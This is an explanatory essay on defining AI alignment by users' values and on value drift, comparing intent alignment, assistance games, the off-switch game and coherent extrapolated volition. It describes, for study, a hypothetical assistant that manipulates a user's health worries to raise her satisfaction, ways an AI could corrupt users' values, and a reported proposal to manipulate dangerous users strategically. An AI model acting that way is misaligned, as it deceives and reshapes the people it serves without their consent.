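# Defining AI alignment by the values a user holds, and the problem of value drift

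## What values, preferences and value drift mean here

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act as people want. Researchers disagree about what this means. Under one family of definitions, an AI is aligned when it serves the values held by its user, the person it works for. These definitions face a difficulty because people's values change, which is called value drift. Someone may no longer care at fifty about what mattered to them at thirty, and an AI system that advises them every day may be one of the reasons.

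*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with an invented user, Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and tells it to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and order her fast food.

"Do what the user wants" could now mean two things. The assistant can refuse to place the order, as Alice instructed when she foresaw this moment, or it can place the order, which is what she wants now and treats her as an adult who may change her mind. Better information about Alice would not settle which to do, since the assistant may know exactly what she wanted both times.

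Developers can set a rule for which request wins. According to *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 edition of the rules that OpenAI writes for its models, explicit instructions outrank implicit ones of the same authority, and after that later instructions outrank earlier ones. Both of Alice's requests are explicit, so under that ordering (which OpenAI may since have revised) she gets her fast food. This is sensible for ordinary changes of plan, but it suits Alice badly. Her first request was meant to bind her later self, and nobody can do that if the later instruction always wins. Under the opposite rule, Alice could never take back a promise made in a fright, even after a doctor had cleared her.

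The second half of the example shows a further problem. Suppose the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned in training that soothing her worries about her health brings more satisfaction than urging her to eat well. It therefore soothes her, and Alice stops worrying, eats as she likes and is, by stipulation, truly satisfied. She now approves of what the assistant did, but at the start she would have found the outcome horrifying and called the assistant's conduct manipulation. Her later approval is not enough to justify that conduct, because the assistant helped to produce the approval.

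### Values, preferences and the layers between them

A value, in the ordinary sense, is something a person cares about across many situations, as Alice cares about her health. A preference ranks particular options, such as a salad over a burger tonight. Alice may prefer a burger at the end of a bad day and still value her health, so asking for one is no sign that her values have changed. The values a person holds are the ones they have at a given time, which may differ from those they would arrive at after long and fully informed reflection.

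The line between values and preferences is less sharp than these two examples suggest. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) use "preference" as the general word and distinguish four layers of it. Short-term wants are urges for comfort, pleasure or relief. Instrumental goals concern the means to an outcome, and people often change the means while keeping the outcome fixed. Identity covers longer commitments, including wishes about which of one's own motives should win. Values are the most abstract layer, and include security, achievement and benevolence. All four can be active in Alice at once: a craving for fries, a plan to lose weight, a picture of herself as someone who keeps her resolutions, and a concern for her own security that motivates the plan.

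Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, draws similar distinctions. It lists five things Claude should attend to in a user. Immediate desires are what the user is asking for, read neither too literally nor too liberally. Final goals are the aims behind the request. For example, someone who wants one bug fixed probably wants the whole program to work. Background desiderata are standards the user might never think to mention, such as staying in the same programming language. Autonomy is the user's right to decide matters within their own life, and wellbeing includes their long-term flourishing.

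The list makes the disagreement in Alice's case easier to describe but does not resolve it. Her immediate desire is for the burger, while her final goal may or may not still be better health. Autonomy supports her second request, but it may also support her first, since a person's right to run her own life plausibly includes the right to make a binding arrangement.

### How a decision model represents what a person wants

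Much of the technical work on alignment uses a reward function, a rule that gives each step of behaviour a numerical score, to stand in for a person's values. If Alice's reward function gives three points to a burger dinner and one to a salad, then in the model Alice prefers burgers. A policy is a rule that specifies what the AI does in each situation, for example "on weekdays order salad, on Saturdays ask". The horizon is the number of future steps whose reward the AI takes into account.

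These pieces fit together in the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that makes one decision after another. It has four parts:

- a set of states, each a description of how things stand at one step (the hour, what is in Alice's kitchen, what she has eaten over the past few days);
- a set of actions open to the AI (order a salad, order a burger, ask her, do nothing);
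- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state once the present state and the action are fixed (late at night an order may fail because the restaurant has closed);
- a reward function R, which scores the move from one state to the next by way of an action.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends on nothing except the present state and the action, so any past meal that still matters has to appear in the description of the present. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward over the horizon H:

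$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

Here π is the policy, s the state and a the action at step t. The expectation averages over everything that might happen, weighted by probability.

An example with invented scores shows how the horizon affects an assistant's choice. Suppose a burger tonight is worth two points more to Alice than a salad, but makes her feel sluggish, which lowers her score by one point on each of the next four days. An assistant with a horizon of one evening counts only the two points gained and orders the burger. With a horizon of five evenings, the assistant also subtracts the four lost points and orders the salad, even though Alice's scores are the same.

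The formula uses a single R that doesn't change over time, so it scores Alice's dinners by the same rule in January and in June. If Alice would give every burger minus ten in January and plus three in June, someone has to decide which scores go into the sum before calculating it. Carroll and colleagues make this problem explicit with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), in which the person's reward function can change and the AI can affect the change.

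In practice, engineers infer the scores from people's choices, clicks and ratings rather than writing them by hand. Carroll and colleagues therefore give a deliberately informal definition of a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning technique would produce from the way the person would evaluate each possible step now. The results of such techniques reflect much besides values. Engineers may infer that a weak chess player wants to lose, that someone who eats a donut after swearing off donuts prefers them, or that an ordinary internet user prefers clickbait. This is why Carroll and colleagues tie the reward function to the person's *cognitive state*, written θ (theta), which covers everything about the person that affects their evaluations, including preferences, beliefs, emotions and hunger.

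Carroll and colleagues do not think all of this counts as a change in values. A person who has just had breakfast does not want another, but whether their reward function has changed is debatable. A person who revises a judgement only because they have learned a new fact has changed a belief. However, Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully separate these factors from preferences in the data, so a shift in a learned reward function is weak evidence that the person's values have shifted.

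### Value drift

The Effective Altruism Forum's topic entry *Value drift* defines the term as change in the values of an individual or a community. The definition is neutral about whether the change is good or bad. According to the entry, people may grow wiser and adopt more sensible positions, but they may also be repelled by the thought of moving to the other end of the political spectrum. The definition also covers sudden changes and changes that people notice, although "drift" suggests something slow and unnoticed.

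Value drift can also have any cause. Alice might come to care less about her health because months of dieting taught her how much she had given up for it. She might grow older and come to value long dinners with friends more than a few extra years of life. A friend might persuade her, or an assistant might manipulate her fears until they were gone. Learning, ageing, persuasion and manipulation all count, and each may leave her with the same values. But if her doctor told her that the original diagnosis was wrong, she could order the burger without any change in her values.

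Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, build a comparably neutral notion into a simulation. Each simulated user has a list of numbers V, the values the user currently holds, and the user's assistant keeps a separate list M, its estimate of those values. At every step the user's values change by the sum of four terms:

$$V(t+1) = V(t) + \Delta V_{\text{intrinsic}} + \Delta V_{\text{social}} + \Delta V_{\text{AI}} + \Delta V_{\text{learning}}$$

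The intrinsic term is a small random fluctuation representing the user's own exploration. The social term pulls the user's values towards the average of their neighbours' values in a social network, and the learning term pulls them towards the values that work best in the current environment. The AI term, α(M − V), pulls the user's values V towards the assistant's estimate M with strength α.

Because the assistant's estimate is partly a record of the user's past values, the AI term can work against drift as well as cause it. If a user now gives health a weight of 0.2, the assistant's outdated estimate is 0.6 and α is 0.1, the assistant raises that weight by 0.04 in one step, back towards its earlier value. The four terms are a useful list but an incomplete one, because they leave out an assistant that pushes the user towards something other than its estimate of their values, as the assistant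 that talked Alice out of her worries did.

Kanwal and Tran gather evidence from psychology and economics on how much people change, and it is strongest for the shallower layers. Hunger and arousal alter how impatient people are and how they judge risk. People plan to wait for a larger reward while both options are distant, then take the smaller one when it comes within reach. After a choice, they tend to rate the chosen option higher and the rejected one lower, most often when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. They favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate and turn against it when they hear the equivalent death rate. People also change with age. Adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and to their peers, while older adults give more weight to emotionally meaningful relationships.

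There is less evidence that the deepest layer, abstract values, changes within a person. Kanwal and Tran describe these values as relatively persistent, and the large surveys they cite find differences between generations, which are linked to the economic security people knew early in life. A society's values can change in this way through births and deaths alone, without any individual changing their mind. The evidence therefore strongly supports the claim that what people want varies with age, circumstance and past choices, but it is weaker on how much a given adult's basic values change. On technology, Kanwal and Tran say only that it is plausible that sustained changes in attention alter what people come to seek.

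### The user's drift and the AI's drift

Researchers also use "drift" to describe changes in AI systems. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, study goal drift, the tendency of an AI agent to deviate from its original objective during a long task. They had language models manage a simulated stock portfolio for profit while messages in the simulation pressed them to favour low-emission companies. The older GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, but the newer models kept to it over 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. When newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several kept drifting the same way. Across the experiments, only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift.

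Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, use almost the same phrase for changes during a model's training. They asked language models 550 value-laden questions on eleven topics at successive points in training, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. In one small Llama 3 model, trained on a collection of real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its eventual peak within the first tenth of that training phase.

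In both studies, it is the AI that drifts. Value drift in the user is a separate matter, and either can occur without the other. The assistant in the second half of Alice's story always pursues the same objective, her satisfaction. An engineer who tested it for goal drift would find none, even though Alice had changed. Goal drift is a failure to keep to a target, while drift in the user raises the question of what the target should have been.

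### Three questions for a definition

Anyone who defines alignment by the values a user holds has to decide which of the user's attitudes count, when they count, and what the AI may do to them. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. For example, a developer might decide that only considered values count, not cravings. That rule would exclude Alice's desire for a burger if it were a passing urge, but not if she had thought about it for a year and decided that she no longer cared so much about a long life. The developer would then also need a rule about when her values count.

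Suppose the rule is that the AI serves whatever considered values the user currently holds. The assistant that soothed Alice still follows this rule if she came, on reflection, to endorse her new outlook. To say what, if anything, was wrong with its conduct, the developer needs a standard for which ways of changing a person's values are legitimate.

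## Definitions of alignment that refer to what a user values

Most people who proposed definitions of this kind were working on problems other than value drift. Paul Christiano wanted to separate an AI's motives from its competence, while Dylan Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues wanted to turn alignment into a mathematical problem that a robot could solve. Small differences in the wording of their definitions matter a good deal when we apply them to users whose values change.

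### Intent alignment

Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) defines an AI, A, as aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Here the operator is the user. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later called this property intent alignment, for example in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP.

The definition concerns motives. Christiano compares the AI with a human assistant who is trying their hardest to do what H wants. Such an assistant can be aligned and still misunderstand an instruction, or know too little about H's preferences to see that a side effect is bad. More knowledge would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned. For example, suppose A believes that H likes apples and goes to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts A as aligned, because A is trying to do what H wants, whatever that turns out to be. Philosophers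 would say that A is trying to do what H wants *de dicto* (under that description) but not *de re* (the particular thing that H in fact wants).

A similar distinction arises when the user changes. Suppose Alice wants salads in January and burgers in June. "Do what Alice wants" could mean that the assistant should order whatever she wants at the time, or that it should order what she wanted when she switched it on in January, in which case it would keep ordering salads in June. Christiano does not discuss this case, but the first reading fits his text better. His AI aims to satisfy a description, and different things can satisfy that description in different months. He also allows that an assistant may be wrong about what H wants "at a particular moment in time", which suggests that he expected what H wants to vary.

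On this reading, the AI always aims to do what the user wants, even as those wants change. Alice determines what that involves simply by wanting things, although the assistant has to act on its best guess about what she wants. Christiano applies the same aim to finding out what she wants. The assistant should decide whether to ask her by weighing how much the choice matters to her, how confident it already is, and how annoying the question would be. It can misjudge whether to ask, as well as what she wants, and still be aligned.

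The assistant that soothed Alice out of her health worries was not intent-aligned, because it tried to maximise her satisfaction whether or not she wanted that. A harder case is an assistant that tries to do what she wants but changes her values by accident, perhaps by making burgers so easy to order that she gradually stops caring about her diet. That assistant is intent-aligned unless it ignored a wish Alice had about how her values should develop.

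Values enter this definition only indirectly, through the user's wishes about what the AI does. *What term do people use for the definition of alignment*, a question on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the example of an employer who wants her parents to be well looked after but probably does not intend her employee to look after them. Similarly, an AI that pursued all of Alice's goals might start managing parts of her life that she never handed over to it. The question compares the two kinds of AI to a genie, which carries out requests, and a sovereign, which acts on its own judgement.

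Christiano calls his definition "extremely imprecise", partly because it is unclear what it means for an AI to try to do something. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet people are not motivated to maximise it, so an engineer cannot simply infer an AI's motives from its training objective. Christiano considers "what H wants" even more problematic, and treats clarifying the phrase as part of the alignment problem. But an aligned AI may still fail to learn what a particular user wants, since that is a matter of knowledge.

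### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines value alignment formally. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring someone's reward function from their behaviour, usually assuming that they act optimally and alone. In the cooperative version, also called an assistance game, a human and a robot play together and both receive the reward given by the human's reward function, which the robot does not know at the start.

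*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) gives the parts of the game in full. It is a Markov decision process with two players, so the next state and the reward r depend on both the human's action a^H and the robot's action a^R. The reward also depends on a parameter θ, which picks out the human's objective from a set of possible ones. A probability distribution over starting states and objectives determines how likely each combination is at the beginning. Finally, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The players share the objective

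$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t;\theta)\right]$$

Carroll and colleagues use θ for a person's whole cognitive state, but here it stands only for the objective. In an invented example, θ is the weight Alice puts on health, and 1 − θ is the weight she puts on taste. A salad scores 8 for health and 3 for taste, and a burger scores 2 and 9. If θ is 0.8, the salad is worth 7.0 to her and the burger 3.4. If θ is 0.2, the salad is worth 4.0 and the burger 7.6. Alice knows θ, but the assistant only has probabilities for its possible values. When it sees her choose a salad, it raises the probability that θ is 0.8.

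Because the reward is shared, Alice gains when the assistant learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the human's best policy therefore differs from how she would act alone. Alice might turn down a meal she would normally accept to show how much she minds the salt. They also show that finding the best joint policy reduces to solving a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which the agent cannot see part of the state (here, θ).

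Uncertainty about θ can also give the robot a reason to defer. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies the idea to a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide whether to switch it off. Suppose Alice's assistant is considering a large grocery order, which it thinks is worth 10 points to her with probability 0.6 and minus 10 with probability 0.4. Placing the order at once has an expected value of 2, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the assistant proposes the order and Alice judges it correctly, she accepts the good order and refuses the bad one, so the expected value is 6. Writing U for the unknown worth of the action, the incentive to wait is

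$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

which in this case is 4. If the assistant already knew that Alice wanted the groceries, both terms would equal 10 and it would gain nothing by asking.

This kind of deference depends on the human being a good judge. With the same numbers, if Alice decides wrongly four times in ten, waiting for her is worth only 2, the same as going ahead without her. *The Off-Switch Game* also reports that a robot made more uncertain than necessary serves people less well, because it has less information about what they want. This loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from.

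The model does not allow for value drift. θ is drawn at random once, along with the initial state, and stays fixed as the state of the world changes. A designer can still build foreseeable changes into the reward function, for example by making the reward for a healthy meal depend on Alice's age. But Alice cannot start weighing health against taste in a way that θ did not already specify.

This assumption makes an assistant that learns from Alice slow to notice when her values change. Suppose that nine out of ten of her dinners reflect her true θ, and that the assistant starts out considering 0.8 and 0.2 equally likely values of θ. It watches her eat a hundred salads, after which she changes and eats only burgers. The order of the dinners doesn't affect the calculation, so the assistant needs to see a hundred burgers before it is back to even odds. For most of that time it would be nearly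 certain that she still puts health first, and would have almost no incentive to ask. An engineer could make the assistant give older dinners less weight, but that amounts to admitting that θ can change.

The game also cannot represent manipulation of Alice's values, because neither player's actions affect θ. The AI has no incentive to change her values, but only because the model makes such a change impossible.

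### Alignment as agreement between two rankings

Gordon Worley, who has also written on AI safety, tried to state the relation between an AI and humanity without assuming any particular way of building the AI. He starts from utility functions, which attach a number to each choice so that a preferred choice gets a higher number. Requiring A and H to have the same utility function would ask too much. People may not have preferences consistent enough to yield one, and an AI will need preferences on matters to which people are indifferent. Worley therefore compares only the order in which A and H place things. His first formal statement is that A is aligned with H over a set of choices if, for every pair of choices x and y,

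$$U_H(x)\le U_H(y)\;\Rightarrow\;U_A(x)\le U_A(y)$$

Taken literally, the formula is stricter than he intended. He wants the AI to be free to prefer either option where humanity has no preference. But if x and y have equal value for H, the condition applies in both directions and makes them equal for A too. Making both inequalities strict would fix this.

Worley then weakens the condition by replacing utility functions with looser rankings, since human preferences are often inconsistent. He also observes that an AI has only its own model of what people want, and could meet the condition trivially if that model were very crude. His final version requires that the AI's ranking follow the human ranking as the AI understands it, and that people be able to see that it does. He states both requirements in terms of conscious thoughts because he assumes that any AI worthy of the name will be conscious,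 but they make sense without that assumption.

None of the versions includes a time, so the rankings could come from any date. More importantly for value drift, the condition holds whenever the two rankings agree, regardless of which one changed. An assistant that ranks burgers first can satisfy it either by learning that Alice prefers salads and changing its own ranking, or by persuading her to prefer burgers.

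### Serving only the user's current values

In *On The Formal Definition of Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the author wants to remain able to update their own values over time, but does not want a superintelligence to manipulate them into doing so. The AI should therefore supply accurate information and valid reasoning, and let the user choose what to value. It works out the best plan for achieving the user's values and explains it. The user follows the plan only if they accept the reasoning.

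Here the user's values can vary freely and the division of labour stays fixed. The AI is responsible for facts and plans, and the user alone may revise the values that the plans serve. The author adds that the AI should not even predict how those values will change. (Whether anyone can supply information and plans without influencing the listener's values is a separate matter, and the author's further demand, that in any discussion of values the AI should be about as likely to change its mind as the user, belongs with it.)

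The ban on predicting a user's future values makes long plans difficult. If Alice asks at thirty for help choosing a career, the assistant has to judge every year of it by her current values, including years in which she will probably want something else. It can plan again whenever her values change, but by then she may have spent six years at medical school. The ban prevents it from allowing for the likely change in advance.

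The author does not expect everyone to end up with the same values. Two people may agree on all the facts and still ultimately want different things, and each then gets help with their own aims. As an exception, the author says strategic manipulation might be justified in rare cases when someone's values are extremely dangerous. The author calls this a deliberate use of misalignment and treats it as a separate topic.

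### Coherent extrapolated volition

The other approach is to serve values that people do not yet hold. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the risks of advanced AI, proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) in 2004. The AI would work out people's extrapolated volition, which is what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. It would then act on the wishes that cohere, meaning those on which different people's extrapolated volitions agree.

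Extrapolating Alice's values alone could overrule both of her requests. She asked for a strict diet out of fear and for fast food out of tiredness, and with more knowledge and time to think she might want neither. But CEV extrapolates the values of all humanity, so hers would be one contribution among billions. The extrapolation procedure stays fixed, while people's actual values, which are its starting point, can keep changing. Drift can therefore still affect CEV in one respect. If people's values had shifted before the AI began to extrapolate, it might reach a different result, unless the old and new values both lead to the same one.

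A commenter under *On The Formal Definition of Alignment* suggested that its definition "ends up being the same thing as CEV". The author denied this, arguing that an AI following CEV would predict a user's idealised future values and act on them, overriding current preferences if necessary, whereas the post's definition forbids both steps. The author added that CEV assumes values converge, while the post allows them to stay diverse.

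The reply was that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) has to be coherent because it concerns humanity's volition, and that the exception for dangerous values recreates the same structure. The volition is people doing what they want, the extrapolation is their AI advisers looking ahead, and the coherence comes from the rule that nobody may use their freedom to endanger the freedom of others.

The author is right about extrapolation. Looking ahead to the consequences of a plan requires predicting the world, while CEV requires predicting what a person would come to want, and an AI can do the first for Alice without attempting the second. The exception for extremely dangerous values is a bigger problem for the author's case. To decide that someone's values are that dangerous, the AI or its developer needs a standard that does not come from that person, and the definition doesn't provide one.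 Calling the intervention misalignment keeps the definition consistent, but someone still has to choose the standard, and the shared wishes of humanity are an obvious candidate.

### Whether corrupting a user's values is a failure of alignment

In the discussion under *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano and Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written widely on AI safety, disagreed about the case in which an AI tries to do what its user wants but damages the user's values in the process.

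Dai listed several ways in which a well-motivated AI could do this. It might give people so much power, or put them in such unfamiliar situations, that their moral development could not keep pace. It might offer them new options that were hard to resist, like a stronger form of social media addiction. While looking for ways to improve the world, it might in effect search for adversarial examples for human judgement, cases that trick people into a wrong answer. If someone sincerely asked for a moral argument, it might produce one that was persuasive but wrong. Dai objected that Christiano's definition treated such problems as matters of competence rather than alignment, which made them look less important.

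Christiano agreed that the problem was real but wanted a different name for it. He pointed out that a society's values evolve with or without AI, through new technology, the deaths of older people and the pressure to stay competitive. He thought AI was only one influence on this process, and that working on the problem had little in common with getting an AI to have the right motives. Rohin Shah, another participant, thought a well-motivated AI would easily realise that it should help people understand their values, and should avoid irreversible actions until they did. Dai answered that actually helping would be much harder than realising it should help. He also doubted that the AI could tell which actions were irreversible, because what counts as reversible depends on what one values.

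Christiano and Dai disagreed partly about ethics. Christiano described the problem in terms of evolving values and people's preferences about how those values evolve. Dai thought this assumed that there are no right answers about what to value. If there are right answers, a person can be wrong about how they want their values to develop, and an AI that respects those wishes may help them move further from the right values.

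Christiano also explained that by "want" he meant an idealisation that is hard to define, not the word's narrow sense. Dai replied that most readers take both "want" and "values" to mean a person's present understanding of what they want. Christiano's explanation brings intent alignment much closer to CEV than its wording suggests. It also means that an AI that accidentally corrupts its user while trying to serve their idealised wishes has failed to do what the user ideally wants. But it failed through incompetence, so Christiano would still call it aligned, contrary to what Dai hoped.

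Christiano roughly estimated a more than one in three chance that AI would become solidly superhuman within 20 "subjective years". He guessed that failures of alignment would destroy about 20 per cent of the value of the future in those scenarios, which gives an expected loss of about 0.3 per cent a year. He thought work on how society's values evolve was perhaps ten times less cost-effective than work on alignment. Dai thought the existential risk from a well-motivated AI corrupting human values was comparable to that from a badly motivated AI, and roughly estimated both at above 20 per cent if superhuman AI arrived within the same period.

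In the exchange, Dai arrived at a loss of 2 per cent from value drift by taking a tenth of Christiano's 20 per cent. Christiano corrected him, explaining that the factor of ten described how much good extra work would do, not how much value was at risk. Christiano's and Dai's figures of 20 per cent are not directly comparable, because Christiano was estimating the share of value lost and Dai the probability of a catastrophe. All of these figures were guesses made in 2018, without data.

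Christiano and Dai disagreed less in practice than it appears from the numbers. Christiano was content with about ten people working on AI motivation for every one working on value drift. Dai estimated that about 20 people then worked full time on motivation and nobody on drift, so even by Christiano's ratio the field needed two more people working on drift. Christiano also conceded that it is bad to use a definition to raise or lower the priority of a piece of research. Whether value corruption counts as misalignment is therefore a question about words, and how much work it deserves has to be argued separately.

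### How the wider literature defines the term

In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers on value alignment published up to November 2023, and read 85 of them in full. They found that researchers share a broad idea of the topic but define it in diverse and often shallow ways, if they define it at all. Some researchers define alignment as the coordination of objective functions, which the reviewers trace to the influence of the assistance game. Others state a general aim but give little idea of how to reach it, and still others define alignment as a relation between values and social norms. A single researcher did the coding, so another reader might have grouped the papers differently. The reviewers also selected for papers that attempted a definition, so the literature as a whole probably defines its terms less often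 than their sample does.

McKinlay and colleagues also found that authors use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably for what an AI should align with, which makes it easy to switch between definitions without noticing. If Alice's value is health, her goal is to lose ten kilos and her preference tonight is a burger, an assistant can be aligned with any one of these without being aligned with the others.

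Change over time was a recurring topic in the papers, and the reviewers distinguish changes by speed. The values relevant to a care robot can differ from one room to the next, depending on whether it is dealing with a patient or a nurse. A person's priorities shift more slowly, as when someone who used social media for entertainment decides to protect their mental health, but the recommender system keeps entertaining them. Changes in a society may take decades or centuries. For example, people who still value honour no longer fight duels over it. The reviewers conclude that value alignment is an ongoing process between people and machines, and that an aligned system will inevitably become misaligned without regular recalibration. This is hard to reconcile with a constant θ. When the system's picture of its user no longer fits, recalibration also raises the question of whether the system has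 fallen behind or has itself changed the user.

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) raises a different objection, that the usual definition does not specify whose values count. Developers, users and other people affected by a system often want incompatible things, so a system can serve one group perfectly to the detriment of another. LaCroix concludes that alignment is a matter of governance, and that one should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is sacrificed to achieve this. The objection applies even to an assistant with a single user, because the company that built it also has aims for it. The company that built Alice's assistant, for example, may gain more from keeping her content than from keeping her healthy.

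### The four definitions compared

| Definition | Whose values | At what time | Who may change them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | The user's, as wishes about what the AI does | Whenever the AI acts, on the likelier reading | Anyone, including the AI, unless the user wants otherwise |
| Assistance game | The human player's, represented by θ | Every step alike, since θ is constant | Nobody |
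| Current-values definition | Each user's own | The present, until the user updates them | The user alone, apart from the exception for dangerous values |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Humanity's, where they agree | After an idealised process of reflection | People may change the values they hold, but the AI follows the extrapolated ones |

An assistant would handle Alice's request for fast food differently under each definition. An intent-aligned assistant would probably place the order, provided it took her latest request as what she now wants it to do. In an assistance game, the assistant would treat her old and new requests as evidence about the same θ, weigh them together, and perhaps ask her a question. Under the current-values definition, it would tell her how the meal is likely to affect her health and let her decide. An AI guided by CEV would first have to work out what she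 and everyone else would want on reflection, and nobody has said how to do that for a request like hers.

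## Which of a person's attitudes count as their values

These definitions can guide an assistant only once someone decides what a person's values are. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers on value alignment and found that most do not define values and use preferences as a stand-in. This is convenient, because engineers can record what people choose. If choices revealed values, an assistant could learn its user's values just by observing those choices for long enough.

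### Why behaviour cannot settle it

Tom eats a chocolate bar every afternoon, although he could have an apple instead. Perhaps he likes chocolate and doesn't care about the sugar. Perhaps he cares more about his health than about the taste, but gives in when he is tired. Or perhaps he wrongly believes that the bar contains no sugar. An assistant serving Tom's values should buy more chocolate in the first case, keep it out of sight in the second, and tell him that the bar contains sugar in the third.

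Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why watching Tom cannot tell us which explanation is right. They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person's policy π if

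$$p(R)=\pi$$

All three explanations of Tom's snack meet this condition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bar gives him 3 points of pleasure now but takes away 4 points of health later, while an apple gives him 1 point of pleasure and does no harm. If he weighed everything correctly, he would take the apple, since the bar is worth minus 1. But he eats the bar if his planner counts only a quarter of any later harm, which makes the bar seem to be worth 2, or if he thinks the bar is harmless, which makes it seem to be worth 3. And if his reward function gives no weight to health, the bar really is worth 3 to him, and a perfectly rational planner chooses it.

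Tests alone, such as showing Tom the label or asking him in the morning to choose his afternoon snack, would not settle what he values, because we would still have to interpret the results. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows Tom's entire policy, including what he would do in these tests. If Tom reads the label and still eats the bar, we conclude that he was not mistaken about the sugar, but only because we assume that he understands what he reads and acts on it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two, since we can choose the planner that produces this policy whatever the reward function is. Everything Tom does is therefore compatible with his loathing chocolate.

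Some other ambiguities in inferring rewards are less serious. Doubling every reward leaves the person's ranking of options unchanged, and watching someone who chooses optimally in enough different environments removes much of the remaining doubt. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), sufficiently varied environments can even let engineers use a learned reward function in new settings without identifying it completely. But varied environments don't help if the engineers have the wrong planner. A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose an option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If Tom takes the bar nine days in ten, this assumption implies that the bar is worth about 2.2 points (the natural logarithm of 9) more to him than the apple, even if he regrets every bar. *Inverse Reinforcement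 Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a wrong model of choice still yields a well-defined reward function, but it may not be the person's own.

Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. They then describe three absurd explanations that fit any policy:

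- Tom values nothing, and his planner ignores rewards and simply produces what he does.
- Tom gets a reward for exactly what he does at each moment, and his planner always takes the largest immediate reward.
- Tom gets a penalty for exactly what he does at each moment, and his planner always takes the smallest immediate reward.

Each of these explanations is only slightly more complex than a program for Tom's policy. No explanation that fits can be much simpler than that program, because the policy follows from the explanation. We therefore cannot use simplicity to rule out the absurd explanations, or to distinguish a sensible explanation from one in which Tom has the opposite values and is trying to do badly by them.

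These results hold for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, without proof, that any sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to contain so much detail about human bias. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and a sensible explanation would have to include why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their main conclusion holds even if the conjecture is false, because the sensible explanation would then be about as simple as the absurd ones, and choosing the simplest explanation still would not single it out.

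Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs *normative assumptions* that nobody can derive from observation alone. These are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People use such assumptions constantly. For example, if Tom asked a colleague to hide the chocolate, most of us would conclude that he was struggling with temptation.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes one such assumption, called resource rationality. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that many apparent errors come from a sensible use of limited time and mental effort. An assistant that assumed this would learn less from what Tom grabs at four o'clock than from what he buys after some thought. They think the approach may avoid the problem, and it may well help in practice. But it is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann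 asked for, so it does not refute them. They had considered related ideas and thought them extremely difficult to apply.

### Choices, statements and considered values

If choices are not enough, an assistant could ask Tom what he wants. He might say that he hates his chocolate habit, which would be hard to guess from the habit itself. However, people's answers depend on how someone puts the question. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people expressed different preferences depending on whether they had to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Even the order of the questions can alter what people report about their own values. (Asking may also help to form the preference.)

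Much of what AI companies call preference data records people's judgements of quality rather than their values. When people rate a chatbot's replies for training, they usually judge how well a reply follows the instructions, or whether it is harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this is a judgement about whether the reply is good of its kind. Someone can likewise judge a chocolate cake recipe to be excellent without wanting to eat the cake.

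Another candidate is Tom's considered values, which could be defined as what he would want if he knew the relevant facts and thought about them. This covers the case where he is wrong about the sugar, but the assistant may have to set aside what he wants now. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes a person who values smoking only because they falsely believe it has negligible effects on their health, and leaves open whether an AI should help them smoke. Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same idea to all of humanity.

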